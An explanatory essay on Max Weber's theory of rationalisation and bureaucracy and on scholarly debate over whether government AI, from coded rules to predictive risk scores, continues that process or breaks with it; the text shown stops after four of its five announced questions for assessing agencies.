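# Government AI as a continuation of Weber's rationalisation and bureaucracy

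## What Weber meant by rationalisation, bureaucracy and the iron cage

Max Weber (1864–1920) was a German scholar of law, economics and society, and one of the founders of sociology. He held that modern states govern from day to day through trained officials who apply general rules, that this works better than any older way of governing, and that people who come to depend on it may be unable to escape it. Public agencies now give some of the officials' work to artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler software, which help decide who receives a benefit, which jobseekers get support and how a ministry words a document. Several scholars regard this as a further stage of the process Weber described. Others argue that machine prediction and machine-written text break with bureaucracy as Weber knew it. Both groups use Weber's terms, and much of their disagreement depends on what he meant by them.

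Weber never gave a single finished account of bureaucracy. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, trace his account to passages in his political writings and to two texts, one compact and one longer and unrevised, in *Economy and Society*, which his widow, Marianne Weber, published. The lists of bureaucracy's features differ from text to text, and Sager and Rosser advise treating them as a checklist because Weber left them incomplete and not fully coherent.

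### Rationalisation

Rationalisation is Weber's name for the long process by which calculation and general rules replace tradition, favour and feeling. It tends towards a world in which, as he put it in 1919, "one can, in principle, master all things by calculation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) traces the process through fields as different as religion, law, music and architecture, and identifies three features they share: knowledge, impersonality and control. Calculation requires knowledge because people who want to act rationally must first work out the probable consequences. Impersonality grows as workers become figures in an account book, and as judges and officials apply a code where they once settled each dispute on its own terms. Control increases over nature through technology, and over people through discipline in the factory and the office.

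Rationalisation in one field creates demand for it in the next. A firm with double-entry books can work out what each step of production costs, but the figures are of little use if a court may void its contracts on a whim or an official may change the terms of trade to favour a friend. The firm therefore needs law and administration that it can predict, much as it predicts the output of a machine.

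Weber did not consider rationalisation a law of history. He wrote that it had taken very different forms in different cultures and areas of life, and that what is rational from one standpoint may be irrational from another. Anyone who calls an office "more rational" than its predecessor therefore has to say in what respect.

Weber made this point with two pairs of terms, the first of which describes a person's motives for acting. Someone acts with instrumental rationality when she takes an end as given and chooses the most calculable and efficient means to it, taking side effects into account. She acts with value rationality when she does something because she consciously believes it is right in itself, whatever the consequences.

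The other pair, formal and substantive rationality, concerns institutions, such as an economy, a legal system or a public agency. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who translated much of Weber into English, defined both terms for the economy in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947). Formal rationality is the extent to which people can calculate accurately and act on the result. Substantive rationality is the extent to which the outcome provides for a population adequately and ethically, by the standards of a given system of values. The two can conflict. A market with free prices lets firms calculate precisely, but it responds to the demand of people who have money, who may not be the people in need. Similarly, a court that follows its code exactly can reach a verdict that nearly everyone finds unjust.

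The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly equates formal with instrumental rationality and substantive with value rationality. Weber's account of the official shows why they differ. Sager and Rosser read Weber as saying that officials follow rules because they believe in the worth of following rules, which is a value-rational motive. Citizens obey for an instrumental reason, because they expect to benefit from an administration that treats everyone alike. An agency full of value-rational officials can therefore be highly rational in the formal sense.

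### Why people obey

People obey out of habit, fear and self-interest, but Weber thought that none of these holds a system of rule together for long. Rulers also cultivate a belief that they have the right to command. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the 1947 English version of part of *Economy and Society*, Weber sorts authority into three types according to the basis of that belief. Sager and Rosser distrust this translation and use Keith Tribe's newer one, but the two versions agree in substance on the three types.

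Under legal-rational authority, people obey an impersonal order of enacted rules. They owe an official obedience only within the powers the rules give the office, and every official, even an elected president, is bound by the same rules. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief whose position custom has made sacred. Custom fixes some of what he may do, but beyond that he can grant or refuse favours as he pleases, often, Weber remarked, in return for gifts. Charismatic authority, the third type, rests on devotion to a leader whom followers believe to be exceptionally holy, heroic or exemplary, and who typically opposes the established order.

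Patrimonial rule, as Weber called it, is the form of traditional authority that matters most as a contrast to modern administration. The ruler builds a staff who depend on him personally, and offices and decisions follow from loyalty to him and from his favour. In its extreme form, Parsons explains, the ruler treats his authority almost as private property and his subjects as instruments. People with a grievance against a modern official can argue that he misread the rule or exceeded his powers, whereas under a traditional chief they can argue only that he overstepped custom, which leaves many of his decisions open and gives them no rule to cite against those.

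Weber knew that real governments mix the types. He pointed out that even the purest bureaucracy has someone at the top who is not a bureaucrat, such as a monarch, a president, or a minister who needs no professional qualification for the post.

### The bureaucratic ideal type

Weber's model of bureaucracy is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified picture with which to compare real institutions. The scholar exaggerates some features, leaves others out, and combines what remains into a consistent whole. "Ideal" here does not mean desirable, and Weber called such a picture a "utopia" that nobody will find in reality. Sager and Rosser complain that writers on public administration after the Second World War ignored this and made the model a synonym for hierarchy and red tape. An office that departs from the model does not refute it, because the model is useful for showing where and how far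 the office departs. Scholars can use it in the same way to study an agency that runs on software.

The best-known list of features opens Weber's chapter "Bureaucracy" in *Economy and Society*:

1. Laws or regulations divide the work into fixed jurisdictions. They lay down who may give which orders, and what force an official may use to back them.
2. Offices form a hierarchy. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and a person who disputes a decision can appeal to the office above.
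3. Officials work from written documents, "the files", and preserve them. They keep the office apart from the home and public money apart from their own.
4. Officials have trained in a specialised field.
5. The office takes up an official's full working capacity, where formerly people did public business on the side.
6. Officials follow general rules, fairly stable and fairly complete, which a newcomer can learn.

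The last feature means that when a legislature gives an agency power over some matter, the agency must regulate it through general rules, not by issuing a separate command for each case. Weber contrasted this with patrimonial rule, where individual privileges and acts of favour settle nearly everything.

Other features of the official's position are meant to leave him no private reason to decide one way or the other. A superior appoints him, typically on the basis of an examination, and can discipline him. He expects a career of promotions and receives a fixed salary and a pension, which the state needs a stable tax system to fund. He cannot own his post, sell it, or live off the fees it brings in. An elected official falls outside the pure type because he owes his position to voters or party bosses rather than to the hierarchy.

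### Technical superiority

Weber argued that the decisive reason for bureaucracy's advance is that it does the work better than other forms of organisation. He likened its advantage to that of machine production over work by hand, and the merits he listed include precision, speed, continuity and knowledge of the files. He told a conference in Vienna that no machinery in the world works as precisely or as cheaply as "this human machine" (Weber, 1909, *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*).

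Weber was comparing bureaucracy with administration by notables and by collegiate bodies. Notables were landowners and gentlemen who governed their districts unpaid and in their spare time. They work slowly because they have other things to do, and unevenly because they have no superior and follow no common scheme. They save the treasury money, but their delays and imprecision cost the governed a good deal. A collegiate body, such as a board or council, decides jointly, so it has to reconcile its members' views and interests before it can act. Business firms pressed the state for faster administration, and better communications raised the pace further. Weber noted that communications could also shift power towards the centre, and cited Persia, where telegraph officials bypassed local authorities and reported to the Shah.

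Bureaucracy also draws its power from knowledge. Bureaucratic administration, Weber wrote, means fundamentally "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". Officials have professional training, what they learn on the job, and documents that only they hold. Their political master, whether a king, a parliament or the people, is an amateur facing experts. Officials increase this advantage by keeping what they know from the public. Weber called the official secret an invention of bureaucracy and thought that officials defended few things as fanatically.

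Weber based these claims on broad historical comparison, not measurement, and some of his own evidence counts against them. Of the countries he considered, England was the slowest to bureaucratise, because its notables governed tolerably well, yet it was also the home of modern capitalism. He conceded in a footnote to his 1918 essay on parliament that early capitalism did not arise in the model bureaucracies. He also admitted, in a parenthesis, that the apparatus hinders officials from handling a case in the way that best suits it. Moreover, he considered bureaucracy superior only as a means. Weber held that an official who receives an order he thinks wrong should object, but if his superior insists, he should carry it out as if it matched his own conviction. Weber thought this honourable in an official but contemptible in a political leader, who must answer personally for the ends.

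### "Without regard for persons"

Officials work objectively, in Weber's sense, when they decide by calculable rules and "without regard for persons". They ignore the applicant's rank and family, whether they like her, and whether her story moves them. Weber said that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and every other feeling that escapes calculation out of their work. The same rules that stop officials from taking bribes or settling scores also stop them from showing mercy, as a lord in an earlier society might have done out of sympathy or gratitude.

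Rules do not cover everything, and Weber knew the argument that good administration needs free, creative judgement. He answered that even an official with wide discretion (room to decide how, or whether, a rule applies to a case) does not decide as a patrimonial lord does. He wrote that a bureaucracy must in principle be able to back whatever it does with "rationally debatable 'reasons'". The official either brings the case under a norm or weighs means against ends. A citizen can dispute the first kind of reason by showing that the norm means something else or that the facts do not fit it, and the second by showing that the measure will not serve its purpose. Without reasons, the right of appeal, the second item on Weber's list, loses most of its use, because the higher office has nothing to examine.

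Weber came closest to saying how mechanical such decisions could become when he wrote about judges. In the bureaucracy chapter he reported the idea of the judge as an automaton that takes in legal documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict at the bottom, with reasons read mechanically from the legal code. He observed that people reject this idea angrily, perhaps because a consistent bureaucratisation of justice would lead to something like it. He added that legislators themselves sometimes direct judges to consider the individual case.

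A few years later Weber used the image in his own voice. In *Parliament and Government in Germany*, Weber (1918) wrote that the judge in a bureaucratic state with rational laws is "a kind of legal paragraph-machine", which delivers a judgement with "more or less valid reasons". He was discussing capitalist businesses, which want court decisions they can predict. English judges gave them much the same predictability by following precedent. Businesses dislike "cadi justice", Weber's term, borrowed from the title of an Islamic judge, for decisions that rest on a sense of fairness in the single case. Weber did not recommend the automaton, which is better understood as the limit towards which calculable law tends than as a description of how judges work.

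### The lifeless and the living machine

In the same 1918 essay, Weber makes the comparison that comes closest to the subject of computers in government. A lifeless machine, he wrote, is "congealed spirit", human thought that has become fixed in an object. This gives a factory machine the power to make people serve it and to rule their working day. Bureaucratic organisation, with its trained specialists, jurisdictions, regulations and graded ranks of obedience, is a living machine made of the same congealed spirit. Weber argued that the two machines together are building the housing of a future serfdom. People may one day have to submit to it as powerlessly as the slaves of ancient Egypt, *if* they come to think that competent administration and provision by officials is the only value that should decide how they are governed.

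Software that applies regulations fits awkwardly into Weber's division between lifeless and living machines. It is a lifeless machine, but it encodes the rules and jurisdictions that he assigned to the living machine, bureaucracy.

Weber gave several reasons for thinking the iron cage hard to escape. Where bureaucracy had once become solely dominant, as in Egypt and China, it disappeared only when the whole surrounding culture did. He thought modern bureaucracy would be even harder to remove, because its officials have specialised training that those older ones lacked. Socialism, in his view, offered no way out. If the state took over private firms, state and private managers, who now keep each other in check, would merge into a single hierarchy, and a worker with a grievance against it would have nobody to turn to. The apparatus also works for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying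 army need only change the top officials, and when Bismarck resigned as chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had made so dependent on him carried on without him.

Weber contradicted himself on whether being indispensable gives officials power. In 1918 he inferred that officials were growing more powerful from the fact that nobody could do without them. He had rejected that inference in his earlier chapter on bureaucracy, because slaves were also indispensable in economies that ran on their labour, and this gave them no power. In that chapter he left open whether the power of bureaucracy was rising everywhere it spread. The earlier position seems sounder, and it lets us ask, for each agency, who gains when the bureaucracy becomes more capable.

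Weber worried most about bureaucracy's effect on character. In another part of the Vienna speech (*Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"*, 1909), he described a world of "small cogs", people attached to little jobs and striving for slightly bigger ones. They need order and become nervous and helpless when it wavers for a moment. He did not believe anyone could stop bureaucratisation, and he asked what could counter this machinery and keep some part of humanity out of it.

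### From steel shell to iron cage

The phrase "iron cage" comes from Parsons's 1930 translation of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, in which Weber argued that Puritan discipline had helped to build the modern economic order. The Puritans worked hard from religious conviction, while everyone born later has to work that way whether they believe or not. Weber cited the Puritan preacher Richard Baxter, who held that care for worldly goods should lie on the saint's shoulders like a light cloak, easy to throw off. In Parsons's translation, Weber then writes that "fate decreed that the cloak should become an iron cage". The German phrase is *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which the social theorist Peter Baehr translates as "shell as hard as steel" in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"* (2001).

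Parsons gave two accounts of how he chose the phrase "iron cage". In 1975 he called it a rather free translation and could not clearly remember choosing it, but thought he had most likely done so because it suited the puritan background of Weber's interest in the subject. Four years later he was fairly sure that he had looked up John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* (1678) while translating. In that allegory the hero meets a man in an iron cage who despairs because he has sinned and God will not let him repent.

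Baehr thinks the image of the iron cage, borrowed from Bunyan, is misleading. Bunyan's prisoner knows he is in a cage and suffers, while Weber's moderns, "specialists without spirit, sensualists without heart", believe they have reached the highest level of civilisation yet. A cage also leaves its captive's powers intact, and its bars can be filed through. A shell is part of the creature that lives in it. It shelters as well as confines, and growing one changes the creature's nature. Baehr adds that steel is a manufactured and characteristically modern material, whereas iron is ancient, and that Weber could have written *eiserner Käfig*, the plain German for "iron cage", if he had wanted it.

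Baehr's strongest argument is the one from the cloak, since a person can wear a cloak or a shell but not a cage. His argument from metallurgy is weaker, because *stahlhart* is an ordinary German adjective and may carry less meaning than he finds in it. The sociologist Richard Swedberg disagreed with him more broadly, and told him in a letter that the image concerns the suffering of the industrial worker, which would support translating it as "cage". Baehr grants that Parsons's phrase is a great coinage with a life of its own, and that a cage, too, is confining and stultifying.

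He also points out that Weber's famous passage is about the capitalist economy, and that the common phrase "iron cage of bureaucracy" is not Weber's. Still, the 1918 essay uses the same German word, *Gehäuse*, for the "housing" that the two machines are building, so the extension to government has a basis in Weber. The choice of translation affects what would count as evidence. If bureaucracy is a cage, one should look for people who want to get out and cannot, whereas if it is a shell, the worrying sign is that people have stopped wanting to get out.

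### What calculable rule protects

In Weber's view, the predictability that creates the iron cage also lets people plan. Someone who can read the rule for a grant can work out beforehand whether she qualifies, and she needs no patron to put in a word for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Weber as deeply ambivalent because calculable institutions greatly increase people's freedom to pursue ends they choose but also reduce them to cogs.

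Weber linked the protective side of bureaucracy to democracy. Citizens who demand equality before the law and guarantees against arbitrary treatment are demanding formal, impersonal administration, whether or not they like officials, because the alternative he had in mind was dependence on a lord's favour. He wrote in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that formalism prevents arbitrariness. In the 1918 essay, he asked how any remnant of individual freedom could be saved from bureaucratisation, and called it crude self-deception to think that even the most conservative Germans could live without the achievements of the age of the Rights of Man.

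This protection is uneven, however. Formalism appeals most to people who already have a position to secure. People without property gain little from a rule that treats them like the rich. They want courts and offices to even out their chances in life, and Weber thought that judges and officials could do this only by looking informally at the ethical merits of each case, which would again allow arbitrary decisions. He noticed that officials often want to promote the welfare of the people under them, but they usually do so by enacting another regulation and applying it as formally as the rest, so their goodwill does not resolve the conflict.

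### Three kinds of software

The computer programs governments use reach their results in different ways. With coded rules, people write out every step in advance. For example, if a household has two children and an income below a set figure, the program pays a set sum. The same facts give the same answer each time, and anyone who can read the code can trace how. A predictive statistical model starts from records of past cases. A computer procedure finds which recorded traits went together with an outcome, such as long unemployment, and the model then gives each new person a risk score, which estimates how likely that outcome is for someone with those traits. People choose the records, the traits and the outcome, but the procedure sets the weight of each trait. A language model learns patterns from very large quantities of text and generates new text on request, such as a summary, a draft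 letter or an answer to a question. It may word its answer differently when someone repeats a request, and a fluent answer can be false. Agencies also combine these programs, for example by using a coded rule to refer everyone above a certain risk score to an inspector.

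## The dispute over whether AI in government is something new

A program that follows coded rules resembles Weber's official, who applies regulations to each case. Software that produces risk scores or writes text resembles him less, and scholars disagree about how much the difference matters. Some argue that both kinds of software extend calculation to more of government, as regulations and filing systems did before them. Others argue that software that learns from data changes what a file contains, why people comply, and what reasons an official can give.

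### The continuity argument

In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) make the fullest case for continuity. They argue that states have been imposing calculation on social life for several centuries, and that AI continues and intensifies this process. As they read Weber, the core of the process is that instrumental rationality replaces personal rule, tradition and emotion.

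They use the OECD's definition of AI as a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. This covers both coded rules and models that learn from data, and in both cases people set the objectives beforehand. Such a machine fits the idea of instrumental rationality because it takes an end as given and computes the means.

The dispute depends partly on how rationality is defined. Weber's bureaucracy needs both calculation towards an end and general rules that outsiders can learn. A model that predicts fraud accurately but follows no rule anyone could state is highly rational by Mökander and Schroeder's standard, but much less so by the standard of formal rationality if the people subject to it cannot calculate what the office will do.

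Governments can use AI to automate a task, such as calculating a tax return, or to optimise a policy by searching for the version that best achieves a stated goal. Mökander and Schroeder explore optimisation through a thought experiment about taxes and inequality, but their general conclusion about harm applies to both uses.

Some harms occur because a system fails. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, overestimated the likelihood for African Americans. Commercial programs that classify faces by sex were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved the programs after researchers confronted them with the results. Better engineering, independent audits and limits on use can reduce harms like these.

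Other harms get worse as the technology improves: agencies treat people coldly, decisions move to the centre, a single standard replaces many local ones, and governments learn to steer what people want. Mökander and Schroeder write that these harms arise because AI systems work "too well" as tools of instrumental rationalisation. Repairing the software will not help, because it is not malfunctioning. People need to argue politically about which criteria, motives and kinds of evidence should count in public decisions.

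Mökander and Schroeder's most concrete example is consistent enforcement. The philosophers Sparks and Jayaram had argued that automated decisions deserve support because, like the rule of law, they free people from the arbitrary will of individual officials. Mökander and Schroeder agree that automation has this effect, but add that chance and discretion have always softened the impact of laws, and that people might be uncomfortable with their own laws if the state applied every one of them exactly. A filing deadline is a heavier burden when a program fines everyone who misses it than when a clerk will overlook a day's delay.

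Mökander and Schroeder also think the two remedies can conflict. Campaigns for fair, transparent and accountable AI assume that social processes can be measured, and that science can replace unjust arrangements with a rule of reason. Rationalisation rests on the same assumptions, so tighter control over the software may deepen the impersonality that people complain about.

This step is weaker than the rest. Two practices can share an assumption without one making the other worse, and Mökander and Schroeder give no case in which an audit or a duty to disclose led officials to treat people more coldly. A claimant can use an agency's explanation of why it refused her, even though the explanation is also part of rational administration.

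It is also sometimes unclear which kind of harm a case involves. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, linked personal data from several sources in a way that breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. Mökander and Schroeder introduce it alongside COMPAS as one of many systems that caused harm or failed to work as advertised. But SyRI caused this harm by doing what it was designed to do, which was to link data. The remedy was a legal limit on what the state may do with its records, rather than better engineering or a debate about ends.

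Still, they do not share Weber's gloom. They point out that a well-functioning state bureaucracy can leave people more room to lead their private lives as they like. They also think the machine's need for a stated goal can benefit democracy, because once a government has written down what it is trying to maximise, the public can dispute it.

### Other routes to the same conclusion

In *Digital technologies, artificial intelligence, and bureaucratic transformation* (2022), Newman, Mintrom and O'Neill note that data from many countries show bureaucratic public organisations are not disappearing, although some observers expected digital government and AI to end bureaucracy. Drawing on Weber's picture of administration as a machine, they argue that computing reinforces bureaucratic tendencies and can help bureaucracy serve its core purpose. They focus on the survival of a type of organisation,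 and express less unease than Mökander and Schroeder. However, survival proves little by itself, because an agency can keep its name, ranks and budget while completely changing how it reaches decisions.

Muellerleile and Robertson (2017), in *Digital Weberianism*, argue almost the reverse. They accept that the familiar organisation, with its central hierarchy and professional experts, is under pressure and may be breaking up, but they argue that its logic of efficiency, objectivity and rationality survives. In their account, code replaces Weber's rule, the algorithm replaces the procedure, the platform replaces the office and the "digital footprint" replaces the files. The iron cage becomes a "silicon web". Hierarchy persists in the digital platform, whose operator decides how to filter information and who may see it.

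Muellerleile and Robertson also give a different account of why people accept this kind of rule. People accepted the older bureaucracy because trained officials stood apart from politics and followed neutral procedures. Its digital successor relies on the apparent neutrality of numbers, though people with their own interests designed the algorithms that produce them. Muellerleile and Robertson connect this to neoliberalism, by which they mean the spread of economic reasoning into politics, and to the growing authority of private companies. Mökander and Schroeder write mainly about the state and say little about who owns the software.

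Heidelberg (2024) gives the bleakest version of this view in *What's old is new*. He regards AI as functionally similar to bureaucracy and to operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations can best use their resources. In his view, AI perfects bureaucracy by dehumanising it further. Unlike Mökander and Schroeder, he therefore doubts that regulation can bring AI under meaningful human control, because regulation is itself a bureaucratic activity. He also thinks hopes for democratic control are misplaced, because mass democracy already depends on bureaucracy. This inference is too quick, since courts and parliaments depend on officials and still overrule them.

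One objection to all these versions is that they treat AI as a mere tool with no moral weight. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that AI should have the same status as an organisation chart, which has no moral standing but shapes what the people in it can do and who must answer for the result. On this view AI is neither a mere tool nor a being that deserves moral consideration. It extends what responsible people can do, and they remain responsible. This meets the objection as a proposal for how agencies ought to use AI, but whether somebody remains answerable in practice varies from case to case.

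### The case for a break

The most persuasive way to argue that AI departs from bureaucracy is to go through Weber's list of features and show how AI changes each one. Written files are a good feature to start with.

Offices that ran on paper could not keep everything people told them, so they reduced each encounter to a few entries on a form and lost the rest. Dunleavy and Margetts (2023), in *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, call this compression "lossy", a computing term for compression that permanently discards some of the data. The entries served the form's original purpose but were nearly useless for any other. Early government computers stored the same few entries. The targets and performance indicators that later spread through public services added more numbers, but agencies still decided in advance what to record.

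Cheap storage means agencies no longer have to reduce cases to summaries or categories. A police force can keep body-camera footage of an entire arrest, and a welfare office can keep a video of an interview where it once kept a summary. AI makes such records usable because it can find patterns in unsorted material, and an agency can search them again years later with better methods and new questions. Dunleavy and Margetts contrast this with older software, which ran on coded rules.

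If they are right, the change is fundamental. Weber's official knew a case through its file, and whoever drew up the form had already decided which facts could matter. An agency that records the entire encounter can put off that decision, or use a model to make it. Officials also lose some of the advantage Weber thought they gained from documents only they held, because citizens now make records too. A video by a teenager, Darnella Frazier, undermined the Minneapolis police department's first account of George Floyd's death and became central to the criminal charges against four officers.

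Much of this is still a forecast. Dunleavy and Margetts say that governments lag far behind large companies, and they cite a 2023 report in which Britain's National Audit Office named outdated systems and ageing data as a key source of inefficiency. They also grant that digital technology at first only improved conventional policymaking, and they use Muellerleile and Robertson's phrase "digital Weberianism" for that stage. Even an agency that keeps all its data can still compress it when making a decision. A risk score, for example, reduces a person's whole record to one number, which compresses it more than most forms did.

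Obedience is another feature of bureaucracy that may not survive. Weber's subordinate knows the rules and could break them, but follows them because he accepts the authority behind them. The sociologist A. Aneesh argued that software can organise work without relying on such obedience. In *Global Labor* (2009), he studied people in India who worked online for corporations in the United States. Nobody could supervise them directly across continents, and the work did not take place within a single firm whose hierarchy could coordinate it. He concluded that the design of the software governed the work. He called this "algocracy" and compared it with bureaucracy, which governs through legal-rational rules, and the market, which governs through prices. Later writers used the word for government by algorithm in general.

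A regulation may tell a clerk not to approve a claim without a birth certificate, whereas a program can hide the approval button until she uploads one. The program has this effect whether or not she has read the regulation or thinks it legitimate. At least at the clerk's desk, the requirement is enforced without the belief in a right to command on which Weber thought lasting rule depends.

Aneesh's evidence comes from private business, though, and the conclusion does not fully apply to the state. An official needs legal authority to commission the program, and a court can review whether the program is lawful. Legal-rational authority may therefore have moved rather than disappeared, as in a system-level bureaucracy, where software decides routine cases and its designers hold the discretion that caseworkers once had.

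Rouvroy and Berns (2013) make the most radical claim in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*. They argue that the analysis of very large data sets dispenses with any average or norm and appears to capture social reality directly. Nineteenth-century statistics, by contrast, described society through the average man, which gave officials a standard from which people could deviate. Rouvroy and Berns build on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used "governmentality" to describe how those who govern steer people's conduct.

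Organisations first collect the traces that people leave behind, mostly without a particular purpose in mind. Software then searches these for correlations. Finally, the organisation uses the correlations to build profiles, anticipates what people who match them will do, and acts before they do it. It never has to address anyone as a person who could understand a rule, agree with it or refuse to follow it. Rouvroy and Berns add that norms persist, because the systems reproduce those already at work in a society while hiding them. The systems also leave out whatever cannot be turned into data.

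This threatens what Weber called "rationally debatable" reasons. If an official refuses a grant because the applicant earns more than the limit, she can reply that he has misread her income or that the limit does not apply to her. But he might instead send an inspector because people who have moved house twice in a year make false claims more often than others. She has broken no rule, the pattern may well be real, and she may well have moved twice, so she has very little to dispute.

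But "without a norm" is too strong. Someone chose to predict false claims rather than, say, unclaimed entitlements, and someone decided how high a score must be before an inspector calls. That cut-off works as a norm even if nobody outside the agency has debated it. A critic can expose it, which would be impossible if government by correlation were as free of norms as it looks. Rouvroy and Berns also write about security, health, administration and business together, so their argument is too general to show how far any one public agency has adopted this form of government.

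### Between continuity and rupture

Evidence from working agencies supports neither side completely. Vogl, Seidelin and colleagues (2020), in *Smart Technology and the Emergence of Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied local authorities in the United Kingdom through documents, a survey, interviews and two illustrative cases. They looked at programs that act with some independence, such as those that help citizens with requests, and at models that help staff make predictions. The councils were at an early stage of using these tools, but in those that had begun, officials and algorithms had become so interwoven in delivering services that Vogl and colleagues describe the combination as a new form, "algorithmic bureaucracy".

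Mökander and Schroeder cite the study by Vogl and colleagues in support of continuity, and part of it does support them. Vogl and colleagues see a chance to improve the bureaucratic machine while preserving fairness, impartiality and standardised treatment. But they also report that people who use the new tools handle complexity with models that adapt to new inputs and changing conditions, whereas an older office would have reduced the problem to a set procedure. Set procedures are close to the centre of Weber's model, so the study can support either side, depending on whether one looks at the values an agency hopes to keep or at how it now handles cases.

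Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, argue that bureaucracy and machine learning are both rooted in classification. They start from the political scientist James Scott's idea of "high modernism", the ambition of states to simplify society so that officials could understand and control it. States imposed surnames so that they could tax individuals, and planners rebuilt the streets of Paris to make the city easier to control. Machine learning also sorts people into categories so that an organisation can act on them, and to that extent it continues what bureaucracies did.

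Farrell and Fourcade see a change in how people can respond to being categorised. When an office sorts people into visible categories, they can accept their category, protest against it or demand that the office redraw it, and officials sometimes give way. The categories an AI system learns may be narrow, short-lived and hard to put into words. The system assigns people to them without notifying anyone, records how they react and adjusts the categories automatically. Farrell and Fourcade liken this process to a market, although these categories, unlike prices, are usually hidden.

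American lending shows the difference. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged borrowers by sex, race or marital status, or refused credit to whole neighbourhoods that were poor and mainly Black, a practice known as "redlining". This was crude and unjust, but anyone who looked at a map could see it. Scores for individual borrowers became widespread after the law had banned discrimination by category. Lenders have since added machine learning, which can use signals as faint as the average battery level of a borrower's phone. Farrell and Fourcade argue that racial disparities persist but have become harder to see, and that people with low scores have trouble recognising that they share a grievance.

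Most of their examples are companies, including lenders, film services and social media platforms. A benefits office has less freedom to invent categories, since a statute usually defines who is entitled to what. Their argument applies more strongly where the law lets an agency choose its own targets, as it often does when inspectors look for fraud or police decide where to patrol.

Farrell's *AI as Governance* compares AI with markets and democracies as well as bureaucracies. All three systems make complicated human relations manageable, and all lose some information in doing so. AI may be a technology that these systems use, or it may be becoming a form of governance itself, with its own ways of representing people and coordinating what they do. In either case it is a social technology, a means of arranging relations between people, as markets and bureaucracies are.

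This comparison weakens the claim that AI ends the loss of information. Statistical models also lose information, though not the same information that forms lose. Models are trained to do well on average, so they tend to do worse on rare cases, and they may give no sign that a case is unusual. A caseworker who meets a family unlike any she has seen can rethink what the policy is for, while a model applies the boundary it has already learned. Models are therefore hard on people whose records resemble few others, who may or may not be the same people whose lives did not fit the boxes on bureaucratic forms.

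### Could anything refute the continuity argument?

If more rule-following and less rule-following both confirm the argument that government AI continues Weber's rationalisation, no discovery about any agency can count against it. When an agency replaces a caseworker's judgement with a coded rule, this counts as rationalisation because a rule has displaced a personal decision. If the agency later replaces that rule with a model that nobody can restate as a rule, this also counts on Mökander and Schroeder's account, because the agency now calculates more. Similarly, if decisions move to one central office, bureaucracy has grown, and if they scatter across platforms and contractors, Muellerleile and Robertson call the result bureaucracy "at a relative distance".

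Defenders of the continuity view can answer that they are offering a perspective, which should be judged by what it helps people notice. Mökander and Schroeder often write this way, saying that the use of AI "can be viewed as" a continuation. Weber's ideal types work similarly. This defence is fair, but it considerably weakens the view, because a perspective can only offer another description to people who call AI new, and cannot show that they are wrong.

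Mökander and Schroeder make one testable claim, that the harms of failure and the harms of success are distinct and need different remedies. If they are right, complaints about coldness, central control and rigid enforcement should persist, or even grow, after an agency corrects its system's errors. If these complaints fade once the errors are gone, the harms are less distinct than Mökander and Schroeder claim.

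Those who see a break can make their position just as hard to refute, because any technique looks new if described in enough detail. A card index differs from a ledger, and a database from a card index, yet few people would say that either one ended bureaucracy. Dunleavy and Margetts's claim is easier to test than most, because a researcher could check whether an agency's decisions now use information that the old form would have discarded.

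"Continuation" could mean either of two claims here. The broad claim is that governments calculate more than they used to. This is almost certainly true, as it would be of any state that had bought computers, whatever it did with them. The narrow claim is that agencies which use AI still govern as Weber's model describes. That claim is worth testing because the answer can differ between agencies.

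The claim that government AI continues Weber's rationalisation can also fail in two ways. An agency that stops deciding by general rules may have adopted a form of government Weber never saw, such as one that decides by correlation. Or, if officials or rulers use the software to reward friends and punish enemies, the agency may have returned to an older form he knew well, even though the technology is new.

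### Five questions for each case

These questions turn the narrow claim into something that evidence from a particular agency can support or undermine.

1. *Are the rules general, and can people know them in advance?* Coded rules meet this standard if the agency publishes them and the code matches the law. Predictive models may make things calculable for one side only. A risk score makes the citizen more predictable to the office, while the office may become less predictable to the citizen, the reverse of what Weber's businessmen wanted from the courts. A model that keeps adapting makes this harder still, because what someone found out about it last year may no longer be true. Published, stable criteria count for continuity, and secret or shifting ones count against it.

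2. *Can the agency give a reason, and can the person dispute it?* A bare score neither brings a case under a norm nor weighs means against ends, so it is not yet a reason in Weber's sense. It becomes one only when someone can say which recorded facts produced it and why those facts should matter to this decision. The reason must also be the real one. An official who accepts a score and then composes a justification has produced a document that looks bureaucratic, but the applicant who disputes it is arguing with something that did not decide her case.

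3. *Is there a record, and is there an appeal?* Richer data could make this easier, since a reviewer might watch the interview instead of reading a summary. The record has to show how the decision came about, however, and the reviewer needs the power to change it. Running the same program again is not an appeal. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) describes public bodies as still overwhelmingly Weberian, partly because administrative law and freedom of information rules keep them so. It expects difficulty from agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a series of steps by themselves. Public bodies tend to oversee AI through approvals at particular moments, and an approval before launch leaves no trace of what an agent did afterwards.

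4. *Does the agency treat people without regard for who they are?* Software feels no sympathy and takes no bribes, so it seems to meet this standard better than any official could. But a score may depend on a person's age, sex or neighbourhood, and then it treats her as a member of a group whose other members behaved in a certain way. Ordinary rules use personal facts as well, such as the number of children in a household. The difference lies in whether the law has made the fact relevant. A family with three children receives more because the legislature decided that it should. If an agency investigates someone because her neighbours cheated, who she is has come back into the decision, although nobody in the office bears her any ill will.

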